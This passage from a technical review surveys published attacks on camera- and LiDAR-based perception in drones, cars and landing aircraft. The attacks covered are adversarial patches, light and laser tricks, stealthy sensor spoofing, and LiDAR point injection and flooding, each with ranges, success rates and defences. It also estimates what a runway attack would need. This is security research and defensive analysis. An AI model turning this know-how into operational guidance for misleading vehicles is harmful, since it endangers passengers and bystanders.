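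Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%. A version trained on more evenly spread conditions reached 83%, and the share of runs that left the runway fell to 0.6%. These results are not good enough for an aircraft, and the second network still failed at the junction, but the improvement suggests that a lack of suitable training images caused much of the original problem.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, worked backwards from unsafe positions to find every starting position and heading from which the camera-steered aircraft would reach them. From some starting points on the right of the runway, the network mistook an ordinary side marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch the colour of the runway, the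 aircraft stayed on the runway.

Darkness had the same effect as the patch. At night the network could not detect the side marking, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting point. Further along, the result reversed because the centreline was too dim at night, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

This failure would be easy to miss in ordinary testing. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random simulations to find it once. Their analysis of all the starting points took about 6.5 hours, and they estimate that simulating a run from each point would have taken 67.5 days.

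A mark on the ground can therefore be enough to mislead the aircraft, even if the attacker has no access to its computers. The tyre-mark result suggests that most marks would not work, and neither study tried to design one that would. A search for natural failures still shows an attacker where and when the system is already weak.

### From errors per image to errors per journey

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tried to calculate how often such errors would take the aircraft off the taxiway. They ran the 24-layer network on 11,108 images from Boeing and sorted its estimates into a few categories, such as "on the centreline" or "left of it". The position category was right for 62% of images and the heading category for 70%. They then used the error rates in a simplified model of the aircraft and controller to calculate the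 probability of leaving the taxiway after a given number of steps.

They also added a check for patterns inside the network that are associated with bad estimates. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of images passed. Among those, position accuracy rose to 66% and heading accuracy to 76%. The calculated risk of leaving the taxiway fell.

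The calculated probability of having to stop was very small, but it assumes that images fail the check independently, which seems doubtful. Under that assumption, if each image has an 18% chance of failing, ten failures in a row should happen about once in 30 million attempts. But if a shadow causes the first failure, the next image will contain almost the same shadow. A long series of failures could therefore be far more likely than calculated, and so could a long series of wrong estimates that pass the check.

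*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with part of this problem by calculating separate error rates for bright and dark images and following the aircraft for 20 steps in each lighting condition. This accounts for lighting that persists, but not for an attacker who chooses each error in response to the previous one.

### False images that match the other sensors

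TaxiNet steers by camera alone. An aircraft with other sensors can check the camera's estimate against their readings, so an attacker may also have to avoid making them disagree. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) studied this in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, using a simulated quadcopter that followed a moving vehicle and, in a second task, landed on it. The drone measured its own movement with GPS and an inertial unit. It used its camera and conventional image processing to locate a square marker on the vehicle, so the attack did not depend on a weakness in a neural network.

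An anomaly detector compares incoming measurements with what the drone's motion should produce. Noise sometimes triggers it by accident, so its alarm rate is never zero. Khazraei and colleagues call an attack stealthy if, for every possible detector,

*P*(alarm during the attack) ≤ *P*(alarm without an attack) + ε

where ε is small. Watching the alarms then tells the operator almost nothing about whether an attack is under way.

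To achieve this, the attacker has to make the false data describe a physically possible flight. The attacker introduces an error too small to distinguish from noise, then lets it grow according to the drone's physics. A slight tilt, for example, accelerates a drone sideways and eventually moves it by metres. The attacker subtracts this growing deviation from the sensor readings and redraws the marker where the camera would have seen it without the attack, so the drone appears to be on course and each new measurement agrees with the last.

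In the simulations, the drone went up to 3 m off course while following the vehicle and 1 m off while trying to land on it. In both cases, the vehicle then left the camera's view. Two detectors, one based on a Kalman filter and one on a neural network, raised alarms about 1% of the time, the same as without an attack. Starting with a larger error made the attack faster but easier to detect.

Altering only the images was much less effective. At a deviation of 0.4 m, the Kalman-filter detector raised an alarm 79% of the time in one task and 65% in the other, because GPS and the inertial unit still measured the drone's real movement.

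For the attack to succeed, the attacker needs an accurate model of how the drone moves, its control commands, live access to its images and sensor readings, and the ability to replace them. Khazraei and colleagues assume the attacker gets this access through the drone's communication network. The attacker does not need to know which detector is in use. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the vehicle's dynamics and controller perfectly and also knows the detector's threshold. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) examines GPS attacks by someone who knows less about the system.

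A large aircraft's inertial unit is a serious obstacle to an attacker, since someone on the ground would have trouble falsifying its readings. However, its position estimate drifts, so it is better at exposing a sudden false movement than a slow one. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) shows that adding a second detector also leaves a stealthy attacker fewer options, because the attack must satisfy an additional condition.

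### Closed-loop research in 2025 and 2026

Most of these studies used small networks and simulators that are now old, so their percentages should not be applied to a current landing system. Newer work has improved the methods more than the test cases. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) still uses taxiing in X-Plane, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) recreates the taxiing task with a simulated wheeled robot.

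The most relevant advance is GUARDIAN, a defence that Rober and colleagues tested against their own attack. It calculates all the positions the aircraft could be in if an attacker had changed each pixel by up to a known amount, and overrides the planned steering if it could be unsafe from any of them. In the taxiing test, it turned the aircraft hard right when some of the possible positions were already off the runway, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds.

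The guarantee holds only if the attack stays within the assumed pixel limit, which a painted pattern or a bright reflection could easily exceed. The method also depends on a table covering all combinations of the aircraft's position and heading. This table grows exponentially with the number of quantities it covers. Taxiing needs three, but the landing simulation described below uses twelve. Rober and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest learned approximations to avoid it.

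Akinwande and colleagues work on proving in advance that a camera-steered vehicle is safe. Nobody can write an exact formula for what a camera will see, so they replace the camera with a small network that generates images for each position and lighting condition. With an earlier image generator, they settled every case in a test of automatic braking for a car, where the previous best method had left 38% undecided. With their own generator and colour images, they have settled just over 80% of cases. These images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The proofs apply to the generated images and don't formally guarantee that a real camera would behave the same way. The proofs also cover changes in lighting but not arbitrary changes to pixels.

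*ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving software, improves how researchers measure an attack's success by subtracting the deviation in an unattacked run from the deviation under attack. This correction accounts for the fact that a vehicle in a closed loop can drift off course without being attacked. Measuring an attack on the original Boeing network would require the same correction, since the aircraft missed its target in almost half of its unattacked runs.

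### From the taxiway to the final approach

Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, tested a complete landing loop. They simulated the last 800 m of an approach by a Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engined aircraft, in calm air. The system found the runway with a YOLO network, located the runway's corners by matching the image to stored reference images, and calculated the aircraft's position with PnP.

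They first gave the controller true positions and added errors to one quantity at a time until the approach broke one of their rules. The controller tolerated errors of up to 6.5 m in sideways position, 2.5° in heading, 15% in distance and 16% in height. The camera's average errors were well below these limits, at about 0.3 m sideways and 0.7 m in height. Even so, using the camera narrowed the range of starting positions the system could handle, from 6 m on one side and 7 m on the other to 4 m and 6 m. In the worst cases, the aircraft swung so far that the runway left the image and the system lost its guidance.

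These limits are probably too generous. The search tried only five samples for each error size, and it never combined errors in different quantities, as an attacker would. The rule for sideways position also allows the aircraft to be more than 100 m from the centreline as it reaches the runway, so an approach could pass the test and still miss the runway. The rules on sideways speed and descent rate were much stricter and accounted for most of the failures.

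Camera-guided landings have also taken place outside simulators. *FalconWing* (2025) describes ten indoor landing trials with a very light fixed-wing drone. In simulated repeats of these approaches, the drone touched down an average of 0.37 m from the centreline with the camera and 0.15 m with exact position data. These trials did not include an attacker. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested an image attack on a runway landing in closed loop.

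Speed is the most obvious difference between taxiing and landing. An airliner approaching at 140 knots travels about 14 times as fast as the simulated Cessna. If its path is 1° off, it drifts 10 m sideways in about 8 seconds, compared with almost two minutes for the Cessna. The airliner also travels farther while replacing an image that fails a check. Ten attempts at one per second take 720 m of an approach, compared with 50 m of taxiway. A landing camera would take images much faster, but successive images would be more alike and so more likely to share a fault.

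An approach is harder to attack than taxiing in one respect, because the runway grows in the image as the aircraft gets closer. Taxiway markings stay about the same size, so the same change to the image can have the same effect repeatedly. On an approach, the same sideways error spans three times as many pixels at 1 km as at 3 km. If the attacker shifts the image by a constant number of pixels, the aircraft steers back towards the centreline as it gets closer. To keep it off course, the attacker has to make the shift larger, which gives the system more chance to detect it.

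A taxiing aircraft that detects a problem can stop within a few metres, while an aircraft on approach has to climb away and try again. In *Autonomous UAV Landing on a Heaving Platform Using Gated Recurrent Unit Prediction* (2026), a camera-guided drone landed on a moving platform in all ten trials, six times on the first attempt and four on a later one. However, a drone that can hover loses much less than an airliner by abandoning an approach.

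## Printed patterns and projected light used against drones

Two research teams have misled the cameras of flying drones, one with beams of light and the other with a patterned umbrella. Both attacks changed the light entering the camera, while the taxiing experiments mostly altered the images after capture. The drone attacks worked within about 20 m, but a landing camera has to detect a runway from several kilometres away.

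### DoubleStar: light that looks like an obstacle

Many drones avoid obstacles with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in different places in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same place. If the lenses are a distance *b* apart, and an object's position differs by δ pixels between the images, its distance is

*Z* = *fb*/δ

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. The software first has to decide which spot in the left image matches which spot in the right. It looks for similar shapes and colours and assumes that a matching pair shows the same object. If the assumption is wrong, the formula gives the distance to something that isn't there.

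*DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) caused this mistake with two light sources. Each looked brighter through a different lens, so the software matched the brightest spots in the two images even though they came from different lamps. Another version used lens flare, the coloured spots that appear when strong light reflects inside a lens. Both are black-box attacks that need no access to the drone, its images or its software.

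The drone attacked in flight was a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, a consumer model that reacts to obstacles within 6 m. With the attacker 7 m away, it braked for a false obstacle and did not move forward when the pilot pushed the throttle. In a mode that follows a moving subject, it drifted off its path. The attack also produced false distances in two stereo cameras sold for robots, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415.

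Zhou and colleagues give the attack's range as 15 m at night and 8 m by day, at 4,000 lux, a light level typical of an overcast day. These figures include false obstacles that appeared too far from the drone to affect it. At 15 m, for example, the only one appeared 16 m away. The range for creating false obstacles close enough to make the drone react was 13 m at night and 7 m by day. The researchers tried each version of the attack three times per experiment and reported the false distances, but no overall success rate.

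The attack could fail in light above 4,000 lux. In bright surroundings the camera shortens its exposure, so the background becomes clearer and the attacker's light stands out less. A fast drone was hard to keep in the beam, and a high one had to be lit from too steep an angle. In the tests, the drone flew at 1 m/s, 2 to 3 m above the ground. Rain, snow and a 20 mph wind did not prevent the attack.

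This was misleading guidance, because the drone warned its pilot about an obstacle that did not exist and acted on it. The RealSense camera can also measure distance by projecting an infrared pattern and detecting how objects distort it. The false obstacle remained when the camera combined both methods, probably because the attacker's light washed out the pattern. Zhou and colleagues expect LiDAR to be harder to fool this way, but did not test it. Their paper does not include a response from DJI.

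### FlyTrap: a target that seems to shrink

Many drones that follow a person judge their distance from the person by how large the person appears in the camera image. A neural network draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. Estimating the distance to a runway from its width in the image relies on the same principle. The drone's method works only while the box contains the whole person.

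*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2026) broke this assumption with a printed umbrella. When the person opens it towards the drone, the network locks onto a small part of the pattern and the box shrinks. The drone responds as if the person had moved away, and flies closer. If the box shrinks to half its proper height, the drone roughly halves its distance before the box returns to that height.

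A pattern that produces the same shrinkage at every distance therefore brings the drone only part of the way. To bring it closer, the researchers simulated the approach and designed patterns in which the network picks out a smaller and smaller area as the drone gets nearer.

The researchers first tested these patterns in white-box conditions, on a drone they had built around known tracking networks. For safety, they carried the drone by hand, moving it forward until the tracking box returned to its original size. From seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m, both patterns designed for the approach brought the drone within 0.5 m every time, while four patterns not designed for it never did. The paper also reports 100% success rates for bringing the drone within 9 m, but these are less impressive because some runs started closer than that.

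The tests on commercial drones were black-box and used real flights, ten for each model.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and it was not one of those designed for the approach. Its pattern looked a little like a standing person. In tests on recorded video against networks they were not designed for, patterns of this kind succeeded 13.1% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the patterns that had worked best in the white-box tests. The commercial drones may have been following a picture of a smaller person. If so, the attack depends less on the details of one network, which makes it easier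 to transfer to other networks but harder to control.

In video recordings, the attack worked well at up to 20 m, and Xie and colleagues think it could reach 30 or 40 m. They rejected projectors because projected light has to outshine the sun and needs a flat surface nearby, whereas a printed pattern reflects whatever light is available. The attack was less successful when both the person and the place were new, with its average score on recorded video falling from 53.6% to 34.0%.

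The drones gave misleading guidance here too. A recording of the DJI controller's screen shows the tracking box settling on a small part of the umbrella while the drone flies forward at 5 m/s and descends at 2.5 m/s. Xie and colleagues informed the manufacturers before publishing.

### From stored images to printed patterns

A pattern is usually less effective once printed. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, a distant camera blurs fine detail, and the pattern's position never exactly matches the simulation. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared digital and physical results for a YOLO detector used to detect cars from 40 to 60 m up. The table shows how much each patch lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present.

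| Patch | Added to stored images | Printed, seen from 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| On the car's roof | 73% | 66% to 80% |
| On the ground around the car | 86% | 25% and 57% |
| Random pattern on the roof | 29% | not reported |
| Random pattern around the car | 21% | not reported |

The ground patch worked best in computer tests but worst outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that it must be precisely aligned with the car, whereas a roof patch stays aligned because it moves with the car. The roof patch lost little of its effect in the street, but in a car park seen from 60 m the reduction ranged from 25% to 79%, depending on the car and the lighting.

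The physical measurements appear to come from an earlier study. Woo and Lee credit them to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which used the same scenes, heights and patch sizes. The table therefore probably compares patterns from two studies, which makes it weaker evidence of how much less effective any single pattern becomes when printed.

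The random patterns show that part of the effect comes from covering or surrounding the car with anything. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) correct for this by comparing each decal with another of the same size. They also restrict the design to colours their printer can produce and detail the camera can resolve. In simulation, the success rate was 12.1%. They detected no effect with printed decals, but the test could not rule out a rate of up to 13.3%, so the simulated figure might still be right.

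Shrestha and colleagues also cite Hartnett and colleagues, who printed patches to fool overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat might be lower than earlier work suggested. On this evidence, a pattern's success rate in digital tests is a poor guide to how well it will work when printed, especially from a distance.

### Longer range on the road

Attacks on road vehicles have worked from further away. In an attack called TPatch, a printed patch misled a car's camera only while a sound signal disturbed the camera's image stabilisation. It succeeded 59% of the time on average from 7 m. The later *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a laser instead of sound and reports an average success rate of 91.9% at 50 m.

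Their attack exploits the fact that most digital cameras record an image one row at a time, which makes a rapidly flickering light appear as a coloured stripe across a few rows. The researchers designed the patch and the stripe together so that the patch has almost no effect on the network until the stripe covers it. An attacker can therefore target one vehicle without affecting others.

The 50 m is the distance from the laser to the car. The patch, a 60 cm square, was between 1 m and 15 m from the camera. In stationary tests, it had almost no effect beyond 12 m, where it covered only about 31 by 31 pixels. The trigger's range has therefore grown about sevenfold since TPatch, but the patch must still be close to the camera.

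The 91.9% success rate was also measured under favourable conditions. It covers two types of attack, hiding a real object and creating a false one, and counts only the best 50 consecutive frames out of about 300. Including a third type, which makes the detector mistake one object for another, lowers the average to about 84%. The car was moving at 5 km/h, and the light level was 511 lux. At 50 km/h, the average for all three types was 56%, partly because the laser was harder to aim. The attacker also knew which network the car used. When the researchers tried the patches on other networks, the average success rate was between 31% and 58%.

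The detectors themselves gave no warning, so this was also misleading guidance. Separate software for finding adversarial patches recognised at least 99% of activated patches, but Liu and colleagues consider it too slow for a moving vehicle.

### From drones to crewed aircraft

These experiments show that physical changes can mislead small drones, slow cars and cameras a few tens of metres above the ground. For a similar attack to work on an airliner's landing system, three further conditions would have to hold, all of them untested. The runway network would have to be vulnerable to printed patterns too, which is plausible because pixel-level attacks work on such networks. The pattern would have to overcome the difficulties described earlier, such as shifting all four corners consistently as the aircraft gets closer. The autopilot would also have to follow the false position despite its other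 sensors.

DoubleStar's method does not apply directly to a landing system that uses PnP, because such a system needs only one camera. Stereo vision would also be of little use 3 km from the runway. If two of the example cameras described earlier were mounted 1 m apart, the runway would shift by only about 2.5 pixels between their images.

FlyTrap is a closer match, since a landing system also infers distance from size. But a false distance does less harm to a landing aircraft than to a drone following a person. If an attack shrank the runway evenly around the touchdown point, the aircraft would seem farther away and higher by the same factor, so it would stay on the same 3° path. It might slow down or start the flare at the wrong time if it had no other measure of height, but a radio altimeter provides one. To steer the aircraft off course, the attacker would have to make the runway appear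 to move sideways or change the apparent angle of the descent.

### What a runway pattern would need

A car 4.5 m long, seen from the side at 3 km, is about 11 pixels wide in the example camera. At the shallow angle of an approach, a flat pattern 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long covers an area about 4 pixels wide and 0.6 pixels high. In a typical LARD 2.0 image, taken with a much shorter focal length, the car would be little more than 1 pixel wide.

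The L-HAWK patch stopped working at about 31 by 31 pixels, which gives a rough idea of the size required. To cover even that much of the example camera's image from 3 km, a flat pattern at the start of the runway would have to be about 13 m wide and 220 m long. At 1 km, 4 m by 60 m would be enough. Runway detectors are different networks with a different task, so the true figures could be several times larger or smaller.

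The camera would also lose fine detail. At 3 km, one pixel covers about 0.4 m across the runway and 7 m along it, and under Shrestha and colleagues' rule, detail finer than a pixel cannot reach the network. The attacker would have to use large blocks of colour, which airport staff and pilots would probably notice.

As the aircraft gets closer, the pattern and the runway grow in the image at the same rate. At any distance, shifting the computed position by 25 m therefore means moving the runway in the image by about 14 times the width of a 1.8 m pattern. The attack could still work, since a small patch can affect a network's output for a much larger area, but the pattern would have a harder task than the FlyTrap umbrella, which only had to draw the tracking box to part of itself.

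Projecting the pattern is much less practical in daylight. Direct sunlight provides up to about 100,000 lux. A projector that emits 5,000 lumens (a measure of total light) over 1,000 square metres adds 5 lux. A camera that divides the range from black to full sunlight into 256 levels would need about 390 more lux to register a change of one level. Raising the brightness by 10% would take about 2,000 such projectors. An area of 1,000 square metres covers only the first 20 m of a 50 m wide runway, and that strip would be less than 3 pixels high from 3 km away.

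### Night, touchdown and small drone pads

At night, the same 5 lux would be visible, because full moonlight is only about 0.2 lux and the camera uses a longer exposure in the dark. The runway's own lights and the aircraft's landing lights could still make the projected image harder to see. Since a runway at night looks mainly like a pattern of lamps, false lamps seem a more natural concern than a projected picture. It is unknown how runway-detection networks would respond to either.

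DoubleStar shone light straight into the lens, which is far more efficient than lighting up the ground. But the light reaching the lens falls with the square of the distance, so moving the same source from 15 m to 3 km reduces it by a factor of 40,000, and moving it to even 280 m reduces it by a factor of about 350. A laser beam spreads less, so distance protects less against it.

Shortly before touchdown, the camera sees the ground in more detail and from a steeper angle, so a pattern of modest size could cover enough pixels to affect the position estimate. An airliner at 140 knots takes only about 10 seconds to fly from 1 km to 280 m before the runway. The short time limits how far a false position estimate can push the aircraft off course, but it also makes the error harder to notice and correct.

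A small drone landing on a pad is much closer to the published experiments. It descends slowly, often within 20 m of bystanders, and its camera points almost straight down. At a height of 10 m, a pattern 1 m wide covers nearly 90 pixels in each direction of a LARD-type camera's image. The same projector spread over 4 square metres adds 1,250 lux, which would be hard to see in full sun but is almost a third of the light in DoubleStar's daytime tests.

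A drone may be vulnerable even when it is not using a camera to find the landing pad. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Davidson and colleagues on the downward-facing sensor that some drones use to hold their position. The sensor measures drift from the apparent movement of the ground, so it relies on the ground staying still. The attack controlled a hovering drone from up to 3 m away. Visual odometry, which estimates an aircraft's movement from successive camera images, also relies on the scene staying still. These experiments did not include an air taxi, which would fall somewhere between a drone and an airliner when landing on a small pad.

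### Blinding the camera

Blinding a camera is much easier than deceiving it, because the attacker only needs to shine enough light into the lens to hide the view, without having to imitate a runway or keep a pattern consistent from one image to the next. Pilots in the United States report thousands of lasers pointed at their aircraft every year, many during approaches, so distance alone is not much protection.

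If glare hides the whole runway, the network finds no box above its threshold and the system reports a loss of guidance. Zhou and colleagues note that tamper detection can easily catch attacks that only disable a camera. They also suggest checking for overexposed pixels as a defence against DoubleStar. On a landing camera, this check would have to tolerate a low sun, reflections from a wet runway and the runway's own lights, or it would cause unnecessary go-arounds.

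Partial glare is harder to handle because if it hides one corner of the runway, PnP can no longer detect an error in the other three. Unless the system rejects any image with a missing corner, light meant only to blind the camera could produce a wrong position.

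## False LiDAR returns and attacks on camera-LiDAR fusion

Glare or a printed pattern may cause an undetected error in the position estimated from a camera's images, so designers often add a second sensor as a check. LiDAR is a natural choice because it measures distance directly and works in the dark. Nearly all published attacks on LiDAR and camera-LiDAR fusion involve cars.

### How a false return moves a point

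A LiDAR's laser pulse travels to a surface and back, so the distance is

*d* = *c*Δ*t*/2

where *c* is the speed of light and Δ*t* is the time until the echo returns. An echo after 667 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means a surface 100 m away, and each nanosecond corresponds to 15 cm. By firing in many directions, the sensor builds up a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions where its pulses hit something.

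A basic LiDAR cannot distinguish its own echo from another pulse of the same wavelength. If an attacker's pulse is stronger than the real echo, the sensor records the arrival time of the attacker's pulse, and the measured point moves along the direction of the beam. Enough points in the right places form a false object. An attacker can also hide a real object by moving its points elsewhere. Because most LiDARs cannot time very short delays accurately, they discard points closer than a set minimum distance, so a point moved inside that distance disappears.

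Some attacks on LiDAR do not require a laser. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic interference to manipulate a LiDAR's output. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studies malware already inside the sensor that an external signal activates.

### Which aircraft use LiDAR to land

No airliner in service uses LiDAR to land, although Airbus includes it in its landing research. Range is the main difficulty. The nine sensors in the largest spoofing study have maximum ranges of 9 m to 300 m, and an airliner at 140 knots covers 300 m in about four seconds. A runway also returns a weaker echo than an upright car at the same distance, because on a 3° approach most of the laser light glances off the surface and continues forward.

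LiDAR suits aircraft that descend slowly and steeply. A helicopter can use it to find level ground that is clear of obstacles. In 2017, a UH-1 helicopter with a system from Aurora Flight Sciences used LiDAR and cameras to choose its own landing sites. Self-flying air taxis would need a similar way to check that their landing pad is clear. Some small drones carry a single-beam laser altimeter to measure height, and a few, such as DJI's Air 3S, have a forward-facing LiDAR that detects obstacles in the dark.

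### Creating false cars

Early attackers could control only a few LiDAR points. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, detect an obstacle about 5 m ahead of a car. Their false points covered only 8° of the sensor's view, which is too narrow for a nearby car. Apollo did not detect an obstacle from any of the simple shapes they tried.

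They then used white-box access to Apollo's neural network to search for arrangements of points that it would mistake for obstacles. An ordinary optimisation method succeeded 30% of the time. It tended to get stuck at local optima, as the gradient attack on rotated runway images did, and sampling more widely raised the success rate to about 75%. In simulations, the false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept a stationary one from setting off. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presented an attack that uses up to 200 false points and does not need white-box access.

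These studies all tested one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested nine LiDAR models, six of them from a newer generation. With better optics, the researchers injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16 from 10 m away, across more than 80° of its view. This was enough to draw a complete car or person, so the attacker no longer needed to exploit a weakness in the network. The points were typically within about 10 cm of their intended positions, although the whole pattern also shifted by about 35 cm between scans.

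However, the VLP-16 was the only sensor on which the researchers could place points in a chosen pattern. A related model fires two pulses at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. The newer sensors had features meant to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and these features also obstruct an attacker.

### What pulse timing and coding prevent

One of these features, timing randomisation, varies the interval between pulses. The attacker cannot predict when the next pulse will leave, so false points appear at unpredictable distances. Their typical scatter ranged from 1.5 m on one sensor to 110 m on another.

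Another feature, pulse fingerprinting, appears to send pulses in pairs with a particular gap and accept only echoes with the same gap. The Hesai XT32, the one sensor in the study with this feature, let through only 113 false points.

Sato and colleagues used their measurements to simulate attacks on object-detection networks and on Apollo.

| Protection in the sensor | Creating a false car (success rate) | Hiding a real car (simulated crashes) |
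|---|---|---|
| None | 80% to 100% | 10 out of 10 |
| Timing randomisation | 16% to 34% | 10 out of 10 |
| Pulse fingerprinting | about 3% lower than with no protection | 0 out of 10 |

The success rates are for five networks trained on the same dataset. In the crash tests, Apollo drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary car, and the attack began when the two were at least 18 m apart.

Random timing works better against attacks that create a fake car, and fingerprinting works better against attacks that hide a real one. To create a car, the attacker has to put points in the right places, which random timing makes difficult. To hide a car, the attacker can put points anywhere, so Sato and colleagues flooded the sensor with pulses without trying to match its timing. Fingerprinting stopped most of those pulses, and the hundred or so that got through were too few to hide a car reliably. But a hundred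 points in the shape of a car were often enough for the networks to detect one.

The training data mattered too. A network trained on the nuScenes dataset accepted the false car every time, however random the timing, while Apollo's own network accepted it 10% of the time on average. Networks hardest to fool with a false car were generally the easiest to prevent from detecting a real one. A landing system that used a network to look for obstacles would face the same trade-off, since a more sensitive network would cause more needless go-arounds.

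The flooding attack is black-box, and in an outdoor test it hid five real cars from Apollo's network for more than ten seconds. The network gave no warning, but the attack leaves a scatter of random points that rarely occurs naturally, and Sato and colleagues suggest checking for it. Such a check could let a system stop giving guidance instead of giving misleading guidance, but it would not recover the hidden scene. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the flooded point cloud as nearly random noise and tries to recover the scene from the full waveform of the returning light instead.

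More complicated fingerprints would be harder to imitate, but eye safety limits the total laser power. If each measurement uses *N* pulses, each pulse gets 1/*N* of the power, and the range falls by a factor of about √*N*. Four pulses would halve the range, a serious loss for an aircraft. Timing randomisation does not reduce the range, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all new sensors.

The study leaves out LiDARs that use 1,550 nm light, so its results may not apply to them. A long-range aircraft sensor might well use this wavelength because it is safer for eyes, which allows stronger pulses.

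### From a car park to a moving car

Aiming a spoofing laser at a moving LiDAR is much harder than aiming it at a stationary one. Until recently, physical experiments had reached a range of at most 15 m, with targets approaching at no more than 5 km/h. In 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) described an automatic roadside system that targeted a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 m away. The attack hid an object from the car's LiDAR at least 96% of the time until the car was within 20 m, roughly its braking distance.

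They also bypassed fingerprinting. With partial knowledge of the sensor's scan timing, they removed at least 96% of the points in a window 20° wide and 16° high. Against a car moving at 60 km/h, this version of the attack worked every time until the car was 40 m away. Fingerprinting, the earlier study's strongest protection against attacks that hide objects, is therefore much less reliable against an attacker with this knowledge.

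When self-driving software controlled the vehicle and it hit a mock car, it was travelling at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, as Sato, Suzuki and colleagues explain on the project's website. They did not combine automatic driving with the high speed. The attack system also relied on a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known, fixed height. An aircraft on approach is descending, so the attacker would also have to track it vertically.

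A vehicle can also find its position by matching its LiDAR point cloud to a map or to earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused errors of more than 4.2 m in all three positioning methods it tested on ground vehicles. An error of that size is small compared with a 50 m wide runway but could put an air taxi partly off its pad. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where distinctive surroundings had made earlier attacks fail. It also showed that comparing the LiDAR position estimate with inertial measurements detects the attack and limits the drift.

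### Fusion when one sensor has the deciding role

The argument for adding a camera is that an attacker would have to fool both sensors at once and make their errors agree. Some tests support this argument. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated attacks that added up to 200 false LiDAR points without regard to what the camera would see. Three fusion networks generally reported a false car less than 5% of the time. A fourth did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

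The same researchers then found a simple attack that the camera does not prevent. A camera can confirm a car's direction but not its distance, so false points directly behind or in front of a real car match the image. The system then relies on the LiDAR alone for the distance. In one example, a car 25 m away returned 238 real points, but 20 false points about 7 m behind it made the system report the car at the false position.

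Hallyburton and colleagues tested eight detection systems, including five that used a camera, and found all of them vulnerable. They simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven of the systems. For nearly every real car between 15 m and 40 m away, they could create a false car in line with it. They counted a real car as vulnerable if any combination of distance and number of points worked, so an attacker who had to guess the combination would succeed less often.

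The attack is black-box, and existing defences did little to stop it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* had proposed a redesigned network that reduced the success rate of that paper's own attack from about 80% to 2.3%. With the new attack, about 90% of otherwise successful attempts still worked against this network. A Kalman filter also failed to stop the attack when the attacker moved the false car gradually. It accepted eight positions out of ten and predicted a collision about a second later. The physical demonstration was more limited because the LiDAR and the attacker's laser were both stationary.

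Attacking only the camera can also work, although LiDAR usually contributes more to locating objects. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested six networks that merge information from both sensors before detecting objects. Camera errors can therefore corrupt the merged information even if the LiDAR data are correct. The researchers had white-box access to the networks and designed patches for the road surface and for individual objects.

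A patch on the road made nearby objects hard to detect for two of six networks, lowering a standard accuracy score from 0.824 to 0.353 in one and from 0.886 to 0.553 in the other. Scores for the other four changed by less than 1.5%. Those four responded mainly to the parts of the image that contained objects, while the two vulnerable networks responded to changes almost anywhere.

A patch on the object itself worked against all six. It reduced the network's average confidence in that object from 0.728 to 0.156, although the network still detected other objects normally. Cheng and colleagues also photographed a printed patch with real pedestrians, whose average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This was only partly a physical test, because they combined the photographs with LiDAR data recorded elsewhere.

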